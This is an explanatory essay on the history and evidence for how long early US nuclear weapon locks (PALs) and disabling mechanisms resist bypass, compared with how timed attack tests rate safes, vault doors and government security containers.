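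Communications were a more practical worry. Holifield said the committee had found one base that relied on commercial and local telephone lines to reach NATO's military headquarters in Paris. A code sent over such a line in wartime might never arrive, which was the failure Lemnitzer feared.

Wiesner answered that any level of command could hold the code. If necessary, a higher headquarters could release it to the American custodian in the field, which would make the weapon as ready as before. Wiesner acknowledged that this would also return control to its earlier level. The lock delays a custodian who has the code by only the minute or two it takes to open. Its protection would therefore depend on commanders withholding the code, and they could release it in a crisis, when Wiesner expected unauthorized use by troops to be a danger.

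### Two to four hours

General Maxwell Taylor, Kennedy's military adviser, visited the laboratories and reported on their progress in *Work Being Done on the Permissive Link* (1962). Sandia was concentrating on a simple combination lock, mainly to protect the Jupiter missiles in Europe, and expected to have it ready for installation the next autumn. Taylor thought the lock was a feasible guard against deliberate misuse, but it was not meant to protect against tampering or sabotage. It "merely imposes a two to four hour delay" on an intruder who could disassemble the warhead.

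The lock was almost certainly the one Sandia later called Category A. Wiesner's memorandum assigned the electromechanical lock to longer-range missiles, which included the Jupiter, and Stevens says the first electromechanical device came to be called Category A.

Taylor's delay time is only partly specified. He described the attacker's skill, but not how many people would be working, what tools they would have, or whether they had seen the design. He also didn't say whether anyone had tested this or Sandia's engineers had only estimated the time. It is unclear whether the time ends when the intruder gets past the lock or when the warhead is ready to use again.

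Still, the figure is useful as an order of magnitude. If Schlosser's opening times also apply to the Jupiter lock, an authorized crew would have needed two and a half minutes at most and a skilled intruder at least two hours, about fifty times as long. That is a considerable difference for a simple device added to an existing weapon. The length of the delay also explains why Wiesner did not expect the locks to defeat an organized group, which could hope to keep a stolen warhead for more than four hours. An allied army that had taken over its own base could hope to keep one for much longer.

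The code was probably not the weak point. If a wrong code took as long to try as the right one took to work, trying all 10,000 four-digit codes would take between three and a half and seventeen days. An intruder who could dismantle the warhead would have finished long before then, and a fifth digit would not have delayed that intruder any further.

Livermore was working on a much more ambitious system, meant to resist tampering as well as misuse. Livermore's scientists had considered an ally seizing a weapon, a disturbed person trying to fire one, a saboteur trying to fire or ruin one, and the theft of a complete weapon. Taylor expected the system to take several years to perfect. It would also need a special communications network to deliver the code in time, and it could go only into new weapons.

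The two projects differed because of choices the scientists made. Taylor found that they had set "their own objectives and criteria", because nobody in government had told them what performance it wanted, which weapons to protect or who would hold the code. Sandia chose a limited problem that it could solve in about a year, while Livermore took on almost the whole problem.

### A limit for accidents but none for attackers

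The same laboratories worked to numerical limits on the risk of an accidental nuclear detonation. For the earliest weapons with their nuclear material sealed inside, the limits ranged from 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 100,000, according to a 1974 review that Stevens cites. The limit later became 1 in a million. Stevens treated such limits as a basis for design decisions. If two designs both met the limit, engineers could choose between them by cost, size or weight, even if one was safer.

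A stated limit also let people discover that they had misunderstood it. One safety rule covered accidents, such as a fire or crash, in which the conventional explosive inside a warhead might go off at a single point. In 1967 and 1968 the weapons community had to confront a case in which a detonation at one particular point had about 1 chance in 1,000 of producing more than the permitted nuclear yield. The warhead could still meet the limit of one in a million if an accident was assumed to have only 1 chance in 1,000 of setting off the explosive at that point. Stevens distrusted this multiplication because it hid the errors in each estimate. In April 1968 the Department of Defense issued a stricter definition, under which the chance of exceeding the permitted yield could be no more than one in a million *given* a detonation at any point.

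No one could have had that argument about a PAL, because use control had no numerical limit. Stevens's reason was that the risk is "threat-dependent", which is fair, since a lock that would almost always stop a lone soldier might never stop a well-equipped laboratory. But use control could still have had a requirement, such as a minimum number of hours that a named type of attacker, with stated tools and drawings, must need to bypass the lock.

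In March 1963 the National Security Council's *Assignment of Highest National Priority to Project PAL* put the installation of PALs in NATO among the country's most urgent projects. By the middle of that year Sandia had taken over Livermore's work on their advanced successors, but it still had no performance specification for them, a year after Taylor had pointed out the lack of guidance.

### The code that held for two weeks

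By then Sandia had sent prototype hardware for the first electromechanical switch to a facility of the National Security Agency, the government's codebreaking organization, to see whether anyone there could find the code. The attempt lasted about two weeks and failed, but this proved little about the switch's security.

John Kane, an engineer in the Sandia division that had developed the switch, was not satisfied with this result. He ran his own experiments and devised a way to pick the code.

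Kane's success made the two-week result useless as a delay time, although the failed attempt was genuine. That attempt showed that one group, using the methods it thought of, did not find the code in the time it spent. A single failure is also very weak statistical evidence. Even if such attempts were independent trials with the same chance of success, one failure would be compatible, at 95% confidence, with a success rate as high as 95%. The trial also tested only picking, so it did not measure how long someone would need to bypass the switch.

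Kane was not independent of the designers, but he had worked closely with this kind of hardware, and Stevens suggested that such "deep immersion" in the relevant technology might be more important in an attacker than independence. Wilkes, the switch's inventor, also moved from designing locks to defeating them when he later took up attacking more advanced systems. Elsewhere in the same history, Stevens listed both immersion and independence as essential for a sound assessment. Independence makes an attacker less likely to share the designer's assumptions, and immersion helps him judge which of them might be wrong.

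The story is limited as evidence because Stevens was not directly involved in this work and relied on the recollection of Bob Stromberg, who had supervised both Kane and Wilkes. Stevens also did not say how long Kane needed, so the two weeks cannot be replaced with a better delay time from this episode. But if Kane's method worked on every copy of the switch, anyone who learned it could have skipped the time Kane spent searching for it.

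In 1963 Sandia made this kind of work a regular job by setting up a "Counter-Effort" division to play the attacker. Gus Simmons led it, with Kane and an electronics specialist on loan as tutors, and the staff called the work "blackhatting". Because its own employees specialized narrowly in nuclear weapons, Sandia also hired two outside organizations, the Stanford Research Institute and a young local firm, to attack the two main candidate technologies between July 1963 and November 1965.

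These teams examined only the hardware. Stevens defined their work to exclude code management, so they would not have tested what happened if a headquarters gave a custodian the code, or if the custodian passed it to someone else. The effort was also short-lived. In 1965 Sandia shelved the new technology until a customer wanted it, and Simmons's division moved on to applications outside nuclear weapons.

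### What is public about each lock

The public record on the early locks is uneven. The fullest official list is the US Department of State's *Control Systems and Combination Locks* (1975). Its date is doubtful because the list includes the W79 artillery shell, which had not entered service by 1975. The Nuclear Weapon Archive, a reference website, has a similar list.

| Lock | Date | Code length | Stated resistance | Assumed attacker | Source for resistance |
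|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanical combination lock | Proposed in May 1962 as an interim measure | Five digits in the official list; three or four in other accounts | No time given; "probably decisive" against an individual and a deterrent to troops | A disturbed individual, or troops acting without authority | White House |
| Category A, an electromechanical lock for missiles | Jupiter version expected in autumn 1962 | Four digits in both lists; five in some other accounts | Two to four hours | An intruder able to disassemble the warhead | Taylor |
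| Category B, an electromechanical lock for bombs that a crew could operate from the cockpit | In use by the time of the official list | Four digits | No public time found | None stated | None |

Sources may disagree about the code length of the mechanical locks because they describe different models. Some accounts say that a three-digit version came first, followed by a four-digit version that let two people each hold half the number. The five-digit figure is harder to explain this way. The discrepancy matters little here because the length of the code does not affect a bypass.

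Writers outside the government have mostly described the difficulty of bypassing a PAL in words rather than numbers. Dan Caldwell wrote in the journal *Survival* in 1987 that designers had recognized the first PALs as relatively easy to bypass and had therefore buried later ones deep inside the weapon. That fits poorly with the proposal of January 1961, which already called for an inaccessible location, unless Caldwell had the external locks in mind. In a 1989 chapter, Caldwell and Peter Zimmerman quoted a weapons designer who said that bypassing a PAL should be as hard as taking out someone's tonsils by way of the opposite end of the body. The words "should be" make this a design goal, and the quotation doesn't specify who would be attempting the bypass.

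A figure of "several hours" also appears in online discussion of PALs. It comes from speculation about a wiring arrangement that designers might have used, and the person who proposed it said no authoritative source had confirmed the idea. Its similarity to Taylor's two to four hours does not make it a second estimate of the same lock.

Installation took much longer than the AEC had expected. In July 1964, a month before Option V was due to be completed, the Department of Defense's *Letter to McGeorge Bundy from the Deputy Secretary of Defense* (1964) enclosed a modified schedule with requirements running into 1966. Thomas Reed, a former Secretary of the Air Force, wrote in *At the Abyss* (2004) that the Secretary of Defense learned during a 1974 quarrel between two NATO members that many tactical weapons had no PALs. Fitting PALs to those weapons took about two more years.

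Better designs were also slow to replace the old ones. According to Peter Stein and Peter Feaver's *Assuring Control of Nuclear Weapons* (1987), about half the American nuclear weapons in Europe still had mechanical locks in 1981, nineteen years after Wiesner called such locks an interim measure.

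## Public claims for later locks that disable the weapon

An intruder who failed to get past one of the first nuclear locks lost only time and could try again. By the early 1960s, weapons engineers were working on locks that would disable the weapon if an attempt failed. Such a lock would only have to detect the attack, rather than outlast the attackers, and trigger a *disabling response*, which leaves the weapon unusable until someone repairs it.

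Suppose a group knows a bypass that works one time in five. Against an ordinary lock it can repeat the attempt until it succeeds. If every failure disables the weapon, a group with one stolen weapon has a 20% chance of success, and a group with three has about 49%. The attackers also cannot learn from their mistakes unless they have other weapons to practise on. (Some tamper-resistant chips work on the same principle and erase their secret keys when they detect an intrusion.)

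### From Livermore's proposal to service use

*Assuring control of nuclear weapons* (Stein and Feaver, 1987) traces the approach to Livermore in 1961, where scientists saw bypass as a harder problem than picking. They began work on a system that would make the weapon unusable if anyone interfered with its PAL, rather than trying to make the lock indestructible. Kennedy gave this approach official backing in an order of June 1962. According to Stevens, the order told the laboratories to develop mechanisms to ensure that a weapon would destroy itself if someone tried to bypass the lock, which Wiesner had just said was necessary to protect against seizure.

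The AEC moved the work from Livermore to Sandia in 1963. Sandia had engineers to spare because atmospheric nuclear tests had ended and the Pentagon was cancelling or postponing new weapons. Stevens estimated that advanced development, work done before any particular weapon needed it, grew from 10 or 15% of Sandia's research and development to more than 40%.

Stein and Feaver wrote that by 1964 the approach had been shown to work, but it is unclear what this demonstration covered. The two outside organizations that Sandia had hired to attack the leading technologies did not finish until November 1965, and nobody had yet defined the threats that the system should withstand. The engineers had probably shown that a mechanism could disable a weapon when triggered, but it would have been much harder to show that no attacker could avoid triggering it.

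Sandia shelved the technology in 1965 for lack of a customer. In his welcoming speech, printed in Los Alamos Scientific Laboratory's *Proceedings of the Tactical Nuclear Weapons Symposium* (1969), Major General Edward Giller of the AEC called command and control "a touchy subject to the Department of Defense". He asked defence officials to think about how they would use such devices, whether or not they wanted them, because planning ahead would save "a lot of retrofit pain".

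According to Stein and Feaver, the system first conceived at Livermore eventually went into weapons with Category D locks and their successor, Category F. Designers created the Category D lock for the warhead of the Lance, a short-range missile, and later used it in bombs. Sandia National Laboratories' *Survey of Weapon Development and Technology*, a set of slides for a 1990s staff course, gives August 1975 as the date Category D was added to the standard connection between aircraft and bombs. From October 1981, that connection also let a crew disable a bomb from the cockpit.

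These locks became common, at least on bombs. Elliott's *US Nuclear Weapon Safety and Control* (2005), an MIT student paper based largely on public reference works, lists thirteen types of weapon then in the stockpile. Five had Category D locks and three had Category F. The other five were ballistic-missile warheads whose locks Elliott could not identify. The paper describes only the B83 bomb's lock as able to destroy vital components, so the category alone may not reliably show how a particular weapon responds to an attack.

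### Wrong codes, tampering and commands

Public sources describe three events that can trigger a disabling response: too many wrong codes, physical tampering, or a deliberate command.

A limited-try lock stops accepting codes after a set number of wrong ones. Sources differ on what then happens to the weapon. Nuclear Weapon Archive's *Principles of Nuclear Weapons Security and Safety* (1997) lists only a "lockout", while Stein and Feaver describe a weapon that no longer works.

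| Lock | Code | After too many wrong codes |
|---|---|---|
| Category B, later version | One code of 4 digits | Lockout until somebody resets the lock |
| Category C | One code of 6 digits | Lockout in one account; a disabled bomb in another |
| Category D | Several codes of 6 digits | Lockout, according to the Nuclear Weapon Archive; a weapon that must return to the plant, according to Stein and Feaver |
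| Category F | Several codes of 12 digits | The same disagreement as for Category D |

A lockout prevents guessing but leaves the weapon intact, so it does not hinder attackers who never planned to use the code. A disabling response makes the weapon unusable for them as well.

The second trigger is tampering. Dan Caldwell wrote in *Survival* in 1987 that designers had enclosed either the PAL or the whole weapon in a protective skin, and that penetrating it in any way would automatically cause irreparable damage. The Department of Defense was more guarded in its 1996 manual, which states that active protection systems "may detect attempts to tamper with the warhead". That could mean that only some systems detect tampering, or that detection is not certain. Caldwell's claim depends on detection being certain, because a skin that an attacker could get through undetected would provide only ordinary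 delay.

With command disablement, a person decides to disable the weapon. The Sandia slides describe the effect as "non-violent outside the weapon case", a great improvement on the earlier plan to blow up weapons with explosive charges fastened to their skins. Stevens watched troops rehearse that plan and admired their efficiency, but he thought about the collateral damage if they carried it out. The 1966 accident at Palomares, Spain, gives some idea of the damage. The conventional explosives in two American bombs went off without a nuclear explosion, and the clean-up removed more than 1,400 tons of contaminated soil, according to Elliott. Guards should be more willing to disable a weapon in time if that won't contaminate their own base. Command disablement still needs a loyal person who is present, has the equipment and realizes that the weapon is about to be lost.

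### The claims and their evidence

Four public statements from 1976 to 1989 suggest how strong these locks were supposed to be. Admiral Gerald Miller testified before a House subcommittee in March 1976. Donald Cotter, a former Sandia manager who had helped introduce the first PALs, wrote a chapter for *Managing Nuclear Operations* (1987). A Harvard research centre published Stein and Feaver's book as an occasional paper, also in 1987. Caldwell and Zimmerman published the fourth statement, the unnamed weapons designer's remark about a tonsillectomy, in 1989.

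| Speaker | Claim | Basis given |
|---|---|---|
| Miller | PALs "reduce the probability of an unauthorized nuclear detonation" | None; Miller said the details were highly classified |
| Stein and Feaver | Someone with the weapon, a set of drawings and a national laboratory's technical capability could not detonate it without the code | This "is currently believed" |
| Cotter | A hint that Category F, unlike earlier locks, is inherently impossible to bypass | A general statement that the electronics use cryptographic techniques |
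| The unnamed designer | A bypass should be about as complex as a tonsillectomy from the wrong end of the patient | None; the remark describes a design goal |

Miller's claim is much weaker than the others but doesn't contradict them. He was describing the whole PAL programme, which still included many mechanical locks, so his wording had to be true of the oldest devices as well as the newest. His claim would also be true of a lock that reduced the probability only slightly.

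Stein and Feaver's claim is the most useful of the four because it specifies the attacker's access, knowledge and skill, which none of the official definitions of use control does. But they give no time limit, and they write "is currently believed" without saying who believed it or why. The belief may have rested on serious testing. A chart in Stevens's history lists Sandia employees who specialized in attacking use-control hardware between 1961 and 1981, and Stevens wrote a review of their work in 1981 as he prepared to take over the division responsible for it.

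Even so, good test results might not have justified the claim. Stevens distinguished design analysis, which looks for weaknesses the designer can correct, from effectiveness assessment, which determines how much protection the design provides. A team may correct every weakness it finds without learning how long a better team would need to find another. To conclude that no team could succeed, the testers would have to rule out methods they had not thought of.

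Cotter was much better placed to know the facts than the two academics, because he had briefed officials in Washington on the first PALs and had helped devise the system for releasing their codes in Europe. That work also gave him a personal stake in the programme's reputation. The only technical reason he gave, cryptography, is stronger evidence that the locks resist picking than that they resist bypass.

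The designer's comparison is a weaker claim than Cotter's hint. It suggests a very high bypass cost rather than denial, because an extremely difficult operation can still be possible.

People without a security clearance cannot check these claims. The public version of Stevens's history leaves out the outcomes of some "contentious but classified events", and he referred readers with the right access to the classified version. Outsiders cannot test a retired lock either, because the slides from Sandia National Laboratories list PAL and command-disablement parts among the hardware to be destroyed when a weapon is dismantled. The accounts by Caldwell, Cotter, and Stein and Feaver broadly agree, but they all appeared in 1987 and may reflect the views of the same small group of officials.

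### Repair time is still delay

Public sources describe the damage as permanent. Caldwell called it "irreparable", and the Sandia slides classify PALs as "reversible" and disablement as "irreversible". Stein and Feaver wrote that the weapon becomes "permanently inoperative" but must then go back to the weapons plant for reassembly. The damage is therefore permanent only for people who lack the parts, equipment and skills to reassemble the weapon.

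Stevens defined command disablement as a delay. The length of the delay depends on who has the weapon. Thieves with no nuclear expertise might never repair it, so for them the delay would amount to denial. A country with its own weapons industry might be able to repair it, but no public source estimates how long that would take.

A disabling response gives enough protection only if the thieves need longer to repair a stolen weapon than the owner needs to find it. If the owner needs 30 days, a repair time of 60 days is enough, but 20 days is not. Both would count as "irreversible" in the Sandia classification, and both are far longer than the two to four hours attributed to the Jupiter lock.

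Sandia taught its staff much the same thing. In its slides, Sandia cautions that use control does not work alone, because it relies on someone still guarding the weapon or being able to recover it. The slides group command disablement and active protection under "weapon denial", but their diagram of protective layers also includes recapture and recovery. Recovery would matter much less if disablement stopped every attacker permanently.

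This makes Stein and Feaver's claim easier to assess. A foreign laboratory might well be unable to detonate a captured weapon as found. It is much harder to believe that a laboratory with the drawings, factory support and several years could never make the weapon work again. The American plant can do so, though it has the original parts and records.

Disabling the weapon also leaves its plutonium or enriched uranium in the attacker's hands. For a state short of such material, it may be the most valuable part of the weapon, even if the electronics no longer work. A group that could not build a weapon might still threaten to spread the material. Sandia's slides treat deliberate dispersal as a separate problem from unauthorized detonation. They list an explosive that is hard to set off and an armoured blanket as protection against dispersal, but do not list disablement.

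By some accounts, France detonated a test device in Algeria during the generals' revolt against President de Gaulle in April 1961 to keep the rebels from seizing it. The detonation left nothing to repair and no usable material, but this is not a realistic option for a weapon stored at an allied air base.

### What the owner gives up

A mechanism that disables a weapon to stop an attacker can also go off by accident. If that happened to one weapon in a thousand each year, an owner of 5,000 weapons would lose five a year on average. If nobody found and repaired the disabled weapons, about 1% of the stockpile would be useless after ten years. In the early 1950s, American officials set a reliability goal of no more than one dud per hundred weapons used, so accidental disabling alone would have reached that limit.

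No public source gives the rate of false triggers. The W47, a submarine missile warhead, did have a protective device that could disable it when it was needed, although this was a safety device and not a lock. Its designers had put a neutron-absorbing wire in the core to prevent an accidental nuclear explosion, and the wire had to come out before the warhead could work. Elliott recounts that the wire grew brittle with age and could break during removal, leaving part inside. The designers eventually abandoned the scheme and modified the warheads in service.

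A disabling response also makes sabotage easier, because saboteurs only need to trigger it. Livermore had hoped to stop saboteurs from ruining a weapon, as Taylor noted in *Work Being Done on the Permissive Link*. A lockout that the custodians can reset would do less damage but would not protect against bypass.

The mechanism must also not make the weapon more dangerous. The 1996 manual calls use control and safety "inseparable" and requires assessors to check use-control designs against the safety rules. Sandia preferred to keep use-control and safety hardware separate. In December 1966 Livermore proposed a mechanical safety feature that would also have served as a form of use control. Jack Howard of Sandia wrote to Edward Teller, who chaired the Air Force committee that had asked for better safety, and urged careful thought before combining the two functions.

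For the armed services, the greatest drawback was reduced readiness. A soldier can correct a mistyped code on an ordinary lock, but a weapon that has disabled itself may have to go back to the factory. American weapons undergo final assembly at the Pantex plant in Texas, so one sent back from Germany would have to cross the Atlantic twice before anyone could use it. In wartime, a disabled weapon would be lost, the outcome General Lemnitzer had feared the first locks would cause.

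Commanders worried about readiness may weaken a protection rather than accept the inconvenience. Stevens described a case involving the first bomb with an improved set of safety devices. The ageing F-4 aircraft assigned to it could not send one of the required safety signals in flight, so the Air Force chose to bypass that device when crews loaded the bomb and keep the aircraft on alert without it. Stevens had argued for a compromise in which the loading crew would send the signal as late as practicable, when they entered the PAL code.

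Elliott repeats a better-known story about the Minuteman, a long-range missile based in the United States. The Strategic Air Command supposedly set every launch code to eight zeros so that the locks would not slow a launch, and did not activate the locks until 1977. Elliott notes that an eight-digit code matches none of the known PAL categories, so the details are uncertain. If the story is true, a disabling response would not have stopped anyone who knew about the zeros, because they could have entered the right code the first time.

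## Timed attack tests on safes, vaults and locks

Outsiders can look up how long a jeweller's safe withstood attack in a test, but they have no such figure to check for a nuclear lock. Safe makers send samples to laboratories, whose staff attack them with a stated set of tools and time the attack. The laboratories work to written standards, most of which anyone can buy, and each rating refers to a particular test. Safe testing therefore gives a good idea of what a delay figure looks like when customers will rely on it.

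### Fifteen to sixty minutes

The best-known American ratings come from UL, a testing company formerly called Underwriters Laboratories. Its standard for burglary-resistant safes, UL 687, names each class after the test. TL stands for tools, TRTL for torches and tools, and TXTL for torches, explosives and tools. The number after the letters is how many minutes the safe must resist the attack. "X6" means that the testers may attack all six sides rather than only the door and front face.

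UL (2009) listed nine timed classes, and a manufacturer's guide, Liberty Safe's *what do safe ratings mean*, explains the times and means of attack:

| Class | Minutes | Means of attack | Surfaces attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| TL-15 | 15 | Tools | Door and front face |
| TL-30 | 30 | Tools | Door and front face |
| TRTL-30 | 30 | Tools and torches | Door and front face |
| TL-15X6 | 15 | Tools | Door and body |
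| TL-30X6 | 30 | Tools | Door and body |
| TRTL-15X6 | 15 | Tools and torches | Door and body |
| TRTL-30X6 | 30 | Tools and torches | Door and body |
| TRTL-60X6 | 60 | Tools and torches | Door and body |
| TXTL-60X6 | 60 | Tools, torches and explosives | Door and body |

For the TL-15 test, American Security's *A TL Rated Safe Guide* lists hammers of up to 8 pounds, pry bars of up to 5 feet and drills of up to half an inch, along with chisels, picking tools and devices that apply pressure. Two testers try to open the door or make a hole of at least 6 square inches. A round hole of that area is about 2¾ inches across, too small for most people's hands, so a safe can fail the test even if the hole would not let a burglar empty it.

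The TL-30 test lasts twice as long as the TL-15 test and adds abrasive cutting wheels and power saws, according to American Security's *WHAT LEVEL OF PROTECTION IS RIGHT FOR YOU?*. A door that holds for 30 minutes against drills could therefore still fail the TL-30 test if it holds for only 10 against a saw.

The test for household safes is much easier. According to American Security's *UL Rated Safes*, the lowest grade of "residential security container" has to withstand one tester for five minutes. It fails if the tester gets past the locking mechanism or makes a hole at least 4 inches across, which is about twice the area of the hole that would fail a TL-15 safe.

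Dean Safe's *truth about tl ratings commercial security safes* explains that all the UL 687 times are net working time, so the clock stops while testers replace a broken drill bit. Burglars who had a tool on the safe for only a third of the time would need 45 minutes of elapsed time to complete 15 minutes of net working time. The point is sound, although Dean Safe sells safes and has an obvious reason to make it.

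Which surfaces of a safe are tested matters as much as how long they resist attack. UL requires the walls of a TL-30 safe to be equivalent to at least an inch of steel, but it does not time an attack on them. UL's *Standard for Burglary-Resistant Safes* even allows a TL-15 or TL-30 safe with a solid metal body to carry a mark permitting an opening for a night-deposit chute to be cut after delivery. The timed rating applies to the door, while the back only has to meet a construction rule, even though a burglar might prefer to attack there if the owner leaves it exposed.

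Vault doors have their own standard, UL 608. UL rates them at 15 minutes (Class M), 30 minutes (Class 1), one hour (Class 2) or two hours (Class 3), again in net working time. Testers may combine mechanical tools, electric tools and cutting torches, but the standard excludes explosives and the thermal lance, a burning metal pipe that can melt through very thick material. The seventh edition, UL (2004), was revised in 2022 and is still current.

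The highest of these ratings, two hours, equals the low end of General Taylor's estimate for the lock on the Jupiter missile. A bank can accept such a short delay because it has an alarm and expects the police to arrive well within two hours.

### Whether the owner would notice

The US government rates containers for classified papers differently from containers for valuables. The General Services Administration (GSA), which sets the specifications, distinguishes three kinds of entry by the traces they leave. Forced entry leaves obvious damage. GSA's *Locks, Combination, Electromechanical* (2011), specification FF-L-2740B, defines covert entry as causing damage that an intruder can repair well enough that the ordinary user won't notice it, but a qualified inspector will. Even the inspector would not detect surreptitious entry.

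Each kind has a separate rating. The container figures come from NAVFAC, the US Navy's engineering command, and from the labels GSA requires on the cabinets. The door figures come from NAVFAC's list of approved vault doors. "Man-hour" means person-hour.

| Product | Forced entry | Covert entry | Surreptitious entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class 5 container | 10 man-minutes | 30 man-minutes | 20 man-hours |
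| Class 6 container | No requirement | 30 man-minutes | 20 man-hours |
| Class 5-W weapons cabinet | 10 man-minutes | No figure on the label | No figure on the label |
| Class 5-A armoury door | 10 minutes | 30 minutes | No figure listed |
| Class 5-V security vault door | 10 minutes | 30 minutes | 20 hours |
| FF-L-2740B lock | No time given | 30 man-minutes | 20 man-hours |

A Class 5 container has to resist a surreptitious attack for 120 times as long as a forced one. This makes sense for secrets, because an owner who finds a cabinet broken open can change codes or plans, whereas an owner who doesn't know that a spy has copied the papers may go on using the same codes for years. A Class 6 container protects the same kind of papers but has no forced-entry rating.

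For weapons, resistance to forced entry matters more than resistance to undetected entry. A thief who takes a rifle gains little by leaving the cabinet undamaged, because someone will notice that the rifle is missing. The label on the Class 5-W cabinet therefore lists only the forced-entry time and carries a warning against storing national security information in the cabinet. Forced-entry time would also be the relevant figure for a stolen nuclear weapon, because thieves who already have the weapon do not need to hide the damage.

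These ratings do not convert directly into UL's. If two people can share all the work, 10 man-minutes takes five minutes, while 15 minutes of net working time with two testers could involve as much as 30 man-minutes. NAVFAC's list of vault doors omits the word "man", so a buyer could reasonably read its "20 hours" as clock time, although the lock specification sets the limit in man-hours.

### Twenty hours of work on a lock

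The lock specification sets a separate limit of 20 man-hours for each of three surreptitious attacks: working out the combination through the dial (manipulation), examining the inside with penetrating radiation (radiological analysis), and listening for sounds or other signals that the lock gives off.

The lock must have at least a million usable combinations. To try them all in 20 hours, a machine would have to make almost 14 attempts a second, which is far too fast for a dial. At one attempt every ten seconds, it would try 7,200 combinations in that time and have less than a 1% chance of success. The 20-hour limit therefore mainly tests whether an attacker can get information from the lock that would shorten the search.

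GSA allows its testers to use automatic dialling machines, and computers to enhance faint signals, which makes the man-hour harder to interpret as a unit. Someone who sets up a dialling machine in ten minutes and leaves it running overnight has used little labour but many hours of machine time. GSA defines each type of entry but not the man-hour, so it is unclear how to count the machine's hours.

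NAVFAC lists FF-L-2740B, from June 2011, as the relevant version of the lock specification, with a second amendment from August 2018. A separate specification from 2022 covers locks for US allies.

### Points instead of minutes

European testers combine time and equipment in one score under the standard EN 1143-1. DIN's *Secure storage units* (2019), the German version of the 2019 edition, is listed as current. The Slovenian version, SIST (2019), defines the *resistance unit* as the burglary resistance that results from one minute's use of a tool with a coefficient of 1 and a basic value of 0.

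The coefficient sets how many units each minute with a tool is worth. It reflects noise, smoke and other effects that make it more likely that someone will detect the burglary. The basic value is a fixed addition for each tool, reflecting how hard the tool is to obtain, transport and use, and the knowledge it requires. The score for an attack is

*V* = Σ(*c* × *t*) + Σ*b*

where *t* is the number of minutes a tool is in use, *c* is its coefficient and *b* is its basic value. The sums run over all the tools in the attack.

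Suppose that hand tools have a coefficient of 5 and a basic value of 0, a power drill has 8 and 10, and a cutting torch has 12 and 25. (These values are invented for the example.) A team gets into a safe after two minutes with hand tools, five with the drill and three with the torch. The time component is 2 × 5 + 5 × 8 + 3 × 12, or 86 units. The basic values add 35, for a total of 121.

The safe's grade depends on two such scores:

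| Grade | Minimum units for partial access | Minimum units for complete access |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 | 30 |
| I | 30 | 50 |
| II | 50 | 80 |
| III | 80 | 120 |
| V | 180 | 270 |
| X | 900 | 1,350 |

Partial access means an opening large enough for a test block of a set size. Complete access means a larger opening or removal of the door. With 121 units for complete access, the safe would just qualify for Grade III if partial access also required at least 80 units.

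Suppose the team could also have gained complete access in 12 minutes with the drill alone. That attack scores 12 × 8 + 10, or 106 units, so the safe drops to Grade II. The drill-only attack takes two minutes longer than the combined attack but sets the grade because it scores lower. The torch raises the combined attack's score because it is noisy, smoky and awkward to carry.

Resistance units are therefore closer to a bypass cost than to a delay time. They are useful for a shop in a busy street, where a quiet attack is more dangerous than a slightly faster one, but less so if the burglars have taken the safe to their own workshop. Nobody there will report the noise, so they would choose the 10-minute attack, and the extra points for the torch would partly reflect a risk they no longer face. An owner who wants to know whether guards will arrive in time needs the attack time as well as the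 grade.

### Testers who know the design

The European Committee for Standardization's *Secure storage units* (2012), an edition withdrawn in February 2026, describes how a team prepares to attack a safe. The members examine the safe and its technical documents, make exploratory attacks if they wish, and plan the main attack. They must choose the tools and methods they think will produce the lowest score. A surprise attack by people unfamiliar with the safe would be a worse test, because much of the result would depend on whether they guessed how it was built.

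The test also removes some of the maker's advantages. The test sample must include any optional feature that could weaken the safe, and the laboratory removes or disables any accessory, such as a time lock, that could raise the score. One member of the team only keeps time and records events. According to American Security, UL's testers also see the drawings and engineering specifications and have about 20 minutes to plan.

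GSA's testers get even more material from the lock maker, who has to submit 40 samples, five sets of drawings, circuit diagrams, the masks used to make the chips, and the source code. The maker may not watch the test. If the lock fails, the maker's representative may examine the sample and learn the details of the failure, as far as security allows.

This access spares the attackers much of the research, so the test mainly measures the effort needed to carry out the attack on one device. That is the right measure for a steel door, because even a burglar who has read the drawings has to cut through the steel, and has to do it again at the next safe.

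Matt Blaze's *Safecracking for the Computer Scientist* (2004) introduced this way of thinking to computer science. It surveys how safes and vaults fail and how the industry measures their strength, and contrasts the philosophy and tools of physical security with those of information security. Safe makers accept that every safe can eventually be opened, and they market safes by how many minutes they resist attack. Computer security specialists can calculate how long it takes to guess a key, but they rarely have a comparable figure for breaking into a whole system.

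The difference arises partly because reusable bypasses are more common in software. Someone who finds a way to defeat software can often put the method into a program that anyone can run, whereas a cutting torch does not work faster on a safe just because someone has already used one on the same model.

Repeating a test makes the figure more reliable, though not by as much as the number of samples may suggest. GSA's 40 locks are used for a series of tests, including vibration, salt spray and electromagnetic pulses. The security test covers at least eight of them, in two groups of four. If testers made one independent attempt on each of eight locks and all failed, the true success rate could still be as high as 31%, at 95% confidence. In practice the attempts are not fully independent, because the same team may repeat the same mistake on every lock.

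According to the European standard, the test results and their repeatability depend on the skill of the testing team, although real burglaries are likely to take considerably longer than the test. The 2012 edition recommended accredited laboratories, audits and joint tests between laboratories to make results more consistent. These measures make it less likely that a safe gets its grade because the testing team was unusually slow.

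Some details of these tests are confidential. The public version of VdS's *Wertschutzschränke, Wertschutzschränke für Geldautomaten, Wertschutzraumwandungen und Wertschutzraumtüren* (2021), a German certifier's rules based on EN 1143-1, gives definitions and grades but omits the test methods for confidentiality. GSA reserves the right to use tests that are "privileged to the Government". Customers can still learn what level of resistance a grade represents without learning how to break in.

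### Tools that arrive after the test

A rating depends on the tools that the testers had. The 2019 edition of EN 1143-1 introduced an extra test with newer tools, and safes that passed it got a "T2" mark after the grade. A Grade III safe without the mark may be as strong as one with it, but no test with those tools has shown this. DIN's *Secure storage units* (2026), a July draft of the next edition, adds a test with hydraulic tools and another mark, "HYD".

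Separate marks are a sensible way to update a standard, because the old grade keeps its meaning and buyers can see which newer attacks a safe has been tested against. They also show that ratings adapt slowly. Burglars can use a new tool as soon as it is in the shops, but a laboratory can test against it only after someone has recognized it as a threat, agreed on a procedure and assigned the tool a score.

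Old equipment also remains in service after requirements become stricter. According to *ISOO Notice 2021-01 GSA Black Label Phase Out*, a page by the container supplier KL Security, the required resistance to surreptitious entry rose from 30 man-minutes to 20 man-hours for Class 5 containers made after March 1991. The government is also phasing out older vault doors, identifiable by their black labels, but agencies have until October 2035 to replace them. Two Class 5 containers can therefore have very different ratings, so a buyer has to check the date of manufacture.

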